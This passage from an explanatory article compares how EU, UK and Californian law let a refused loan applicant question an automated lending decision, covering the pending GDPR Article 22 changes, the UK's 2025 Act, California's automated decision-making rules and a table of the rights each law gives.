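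By December 2026 the proposal had not become law. It needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the change, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft of the Council's position appeared to remove it. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither the Society for Computers and Law nor the law firm Lewis Silkin, in its *Digital Rulebook* (2026), lists a change to Article 22 among that position's amendments to the GDPR, which suggests that the agreed position also omits it.

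The Parliament could bring it back. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin only when the Parliament has agreed on its own position. Until a new law takes effect, the existing wording applies, and Mara's lender still has to comply with it.

Lewis Silkin reports that the Council's position would also let an organisation treat requests for personal data as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", for example if someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. An applicant who asks ten different questions to contest a refusal shouldn't count as abusive. A lender might still argue otherwise, so she would be safer putting the questions in one letter and saying what each is for.

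### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically without meeting any of the three conditions, though they still need a lawful basis for using the data. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

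If Mara lived in Leeds, she would therefore have roughly the same rights after the refusal as in Lyon, but the lender would not have to justify automating the decision. Britain has gone further here than the Commission proposed, since the Commission would keep the three conditions and loosen one of them.

Rules from California's privacy regulator on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business must tell people beforehand what it uses the technology for and how it works. Afterwards, people can ask about the logic and how it led to the result, although the business may withhold trade secrets.

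A business must also let people opt out unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Some decisions about hiring, admissions and the allocation of work are exempt too.

With an opt-out, Mara could refuse automation without having to argue that it was unnecessary. But she wouldn't learn why the lender automated, and opting out would help her only if the alternative were any good. If the lender takes six weeks to process manual applications and a few minutes to process automatic ones, few people will opt out.

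The rules also might not apply to her loan. California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by certain federal financial privacy rules, which probably includes most of what a bank collects for a loan application. She would then depend more on federal credit law, which requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. Those reasons would help her question the prediction fairly well, but hardly anything else about the decision.

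### Which parts each law opens to question

The table compares how these laws treat a decision that all of them cover. The AI Act column shows the rules as they will stand once the postponed duties apply.

| What Mara might question | GDPR | EU AI Act | UK law | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her recorded details | She can see and correct them | No separate right | She can see and correct them | She can see and correct them |
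| The prediction | How the lender used her data to reach it | The main elements of the decision | The logic involved | The logic and the result for her |
| The decision rule | Probably, as part of the procedure applied to her | The system's role in the decision | Probably, as part of the logic | How the lender used the output |
| The optimisation | No clear right | Regulators can examine it | No clear right | No clear right |
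| The training data | Past borrowers can ask about their own records | Regulators can examine them | Past borrowers can ask about their own records | Past borrowers can ask about their own records |
| The choice to automate | Whether it is necessary, if the lender relies on the contract condition | No right for applicants | No right to a reason, but human review afterwards | No right to a reason, but an opt-out or an appeal |

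The gaps in the middle rows are mostly defensible because an auditor can investigate those questions better than an applicant can, but less so where no auditor ever looks. In the EU, Mara can complain to her national data protection authority for free, or a suitable non-profit organisation can complain for her. The authority can order the lender to hand over information that she couldn't obtain herself, though it may still decide that one refused loan doesn't justify a long investigation. It has a better reason to act if the complaint names a suspected fault, such as reliance on records from a recession, and shows that the fault would affect many applicants, than if the complaint only asks for an explanation of the algorithm.

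The last row is the weakest because only the GDPR requires a private lender to defend automation itself, and only if the lender relies on the contract condition. If the lender asks applicants for explicit consent instead, the necessity test doesn't apply. Mara can then ask whether her consent was free, since consent isn't valid under the GDPR if she had no real choice. If she could apply only by ticking the consent box, the lender has to explain why it offered no other way, which is close to what she wanted to know.
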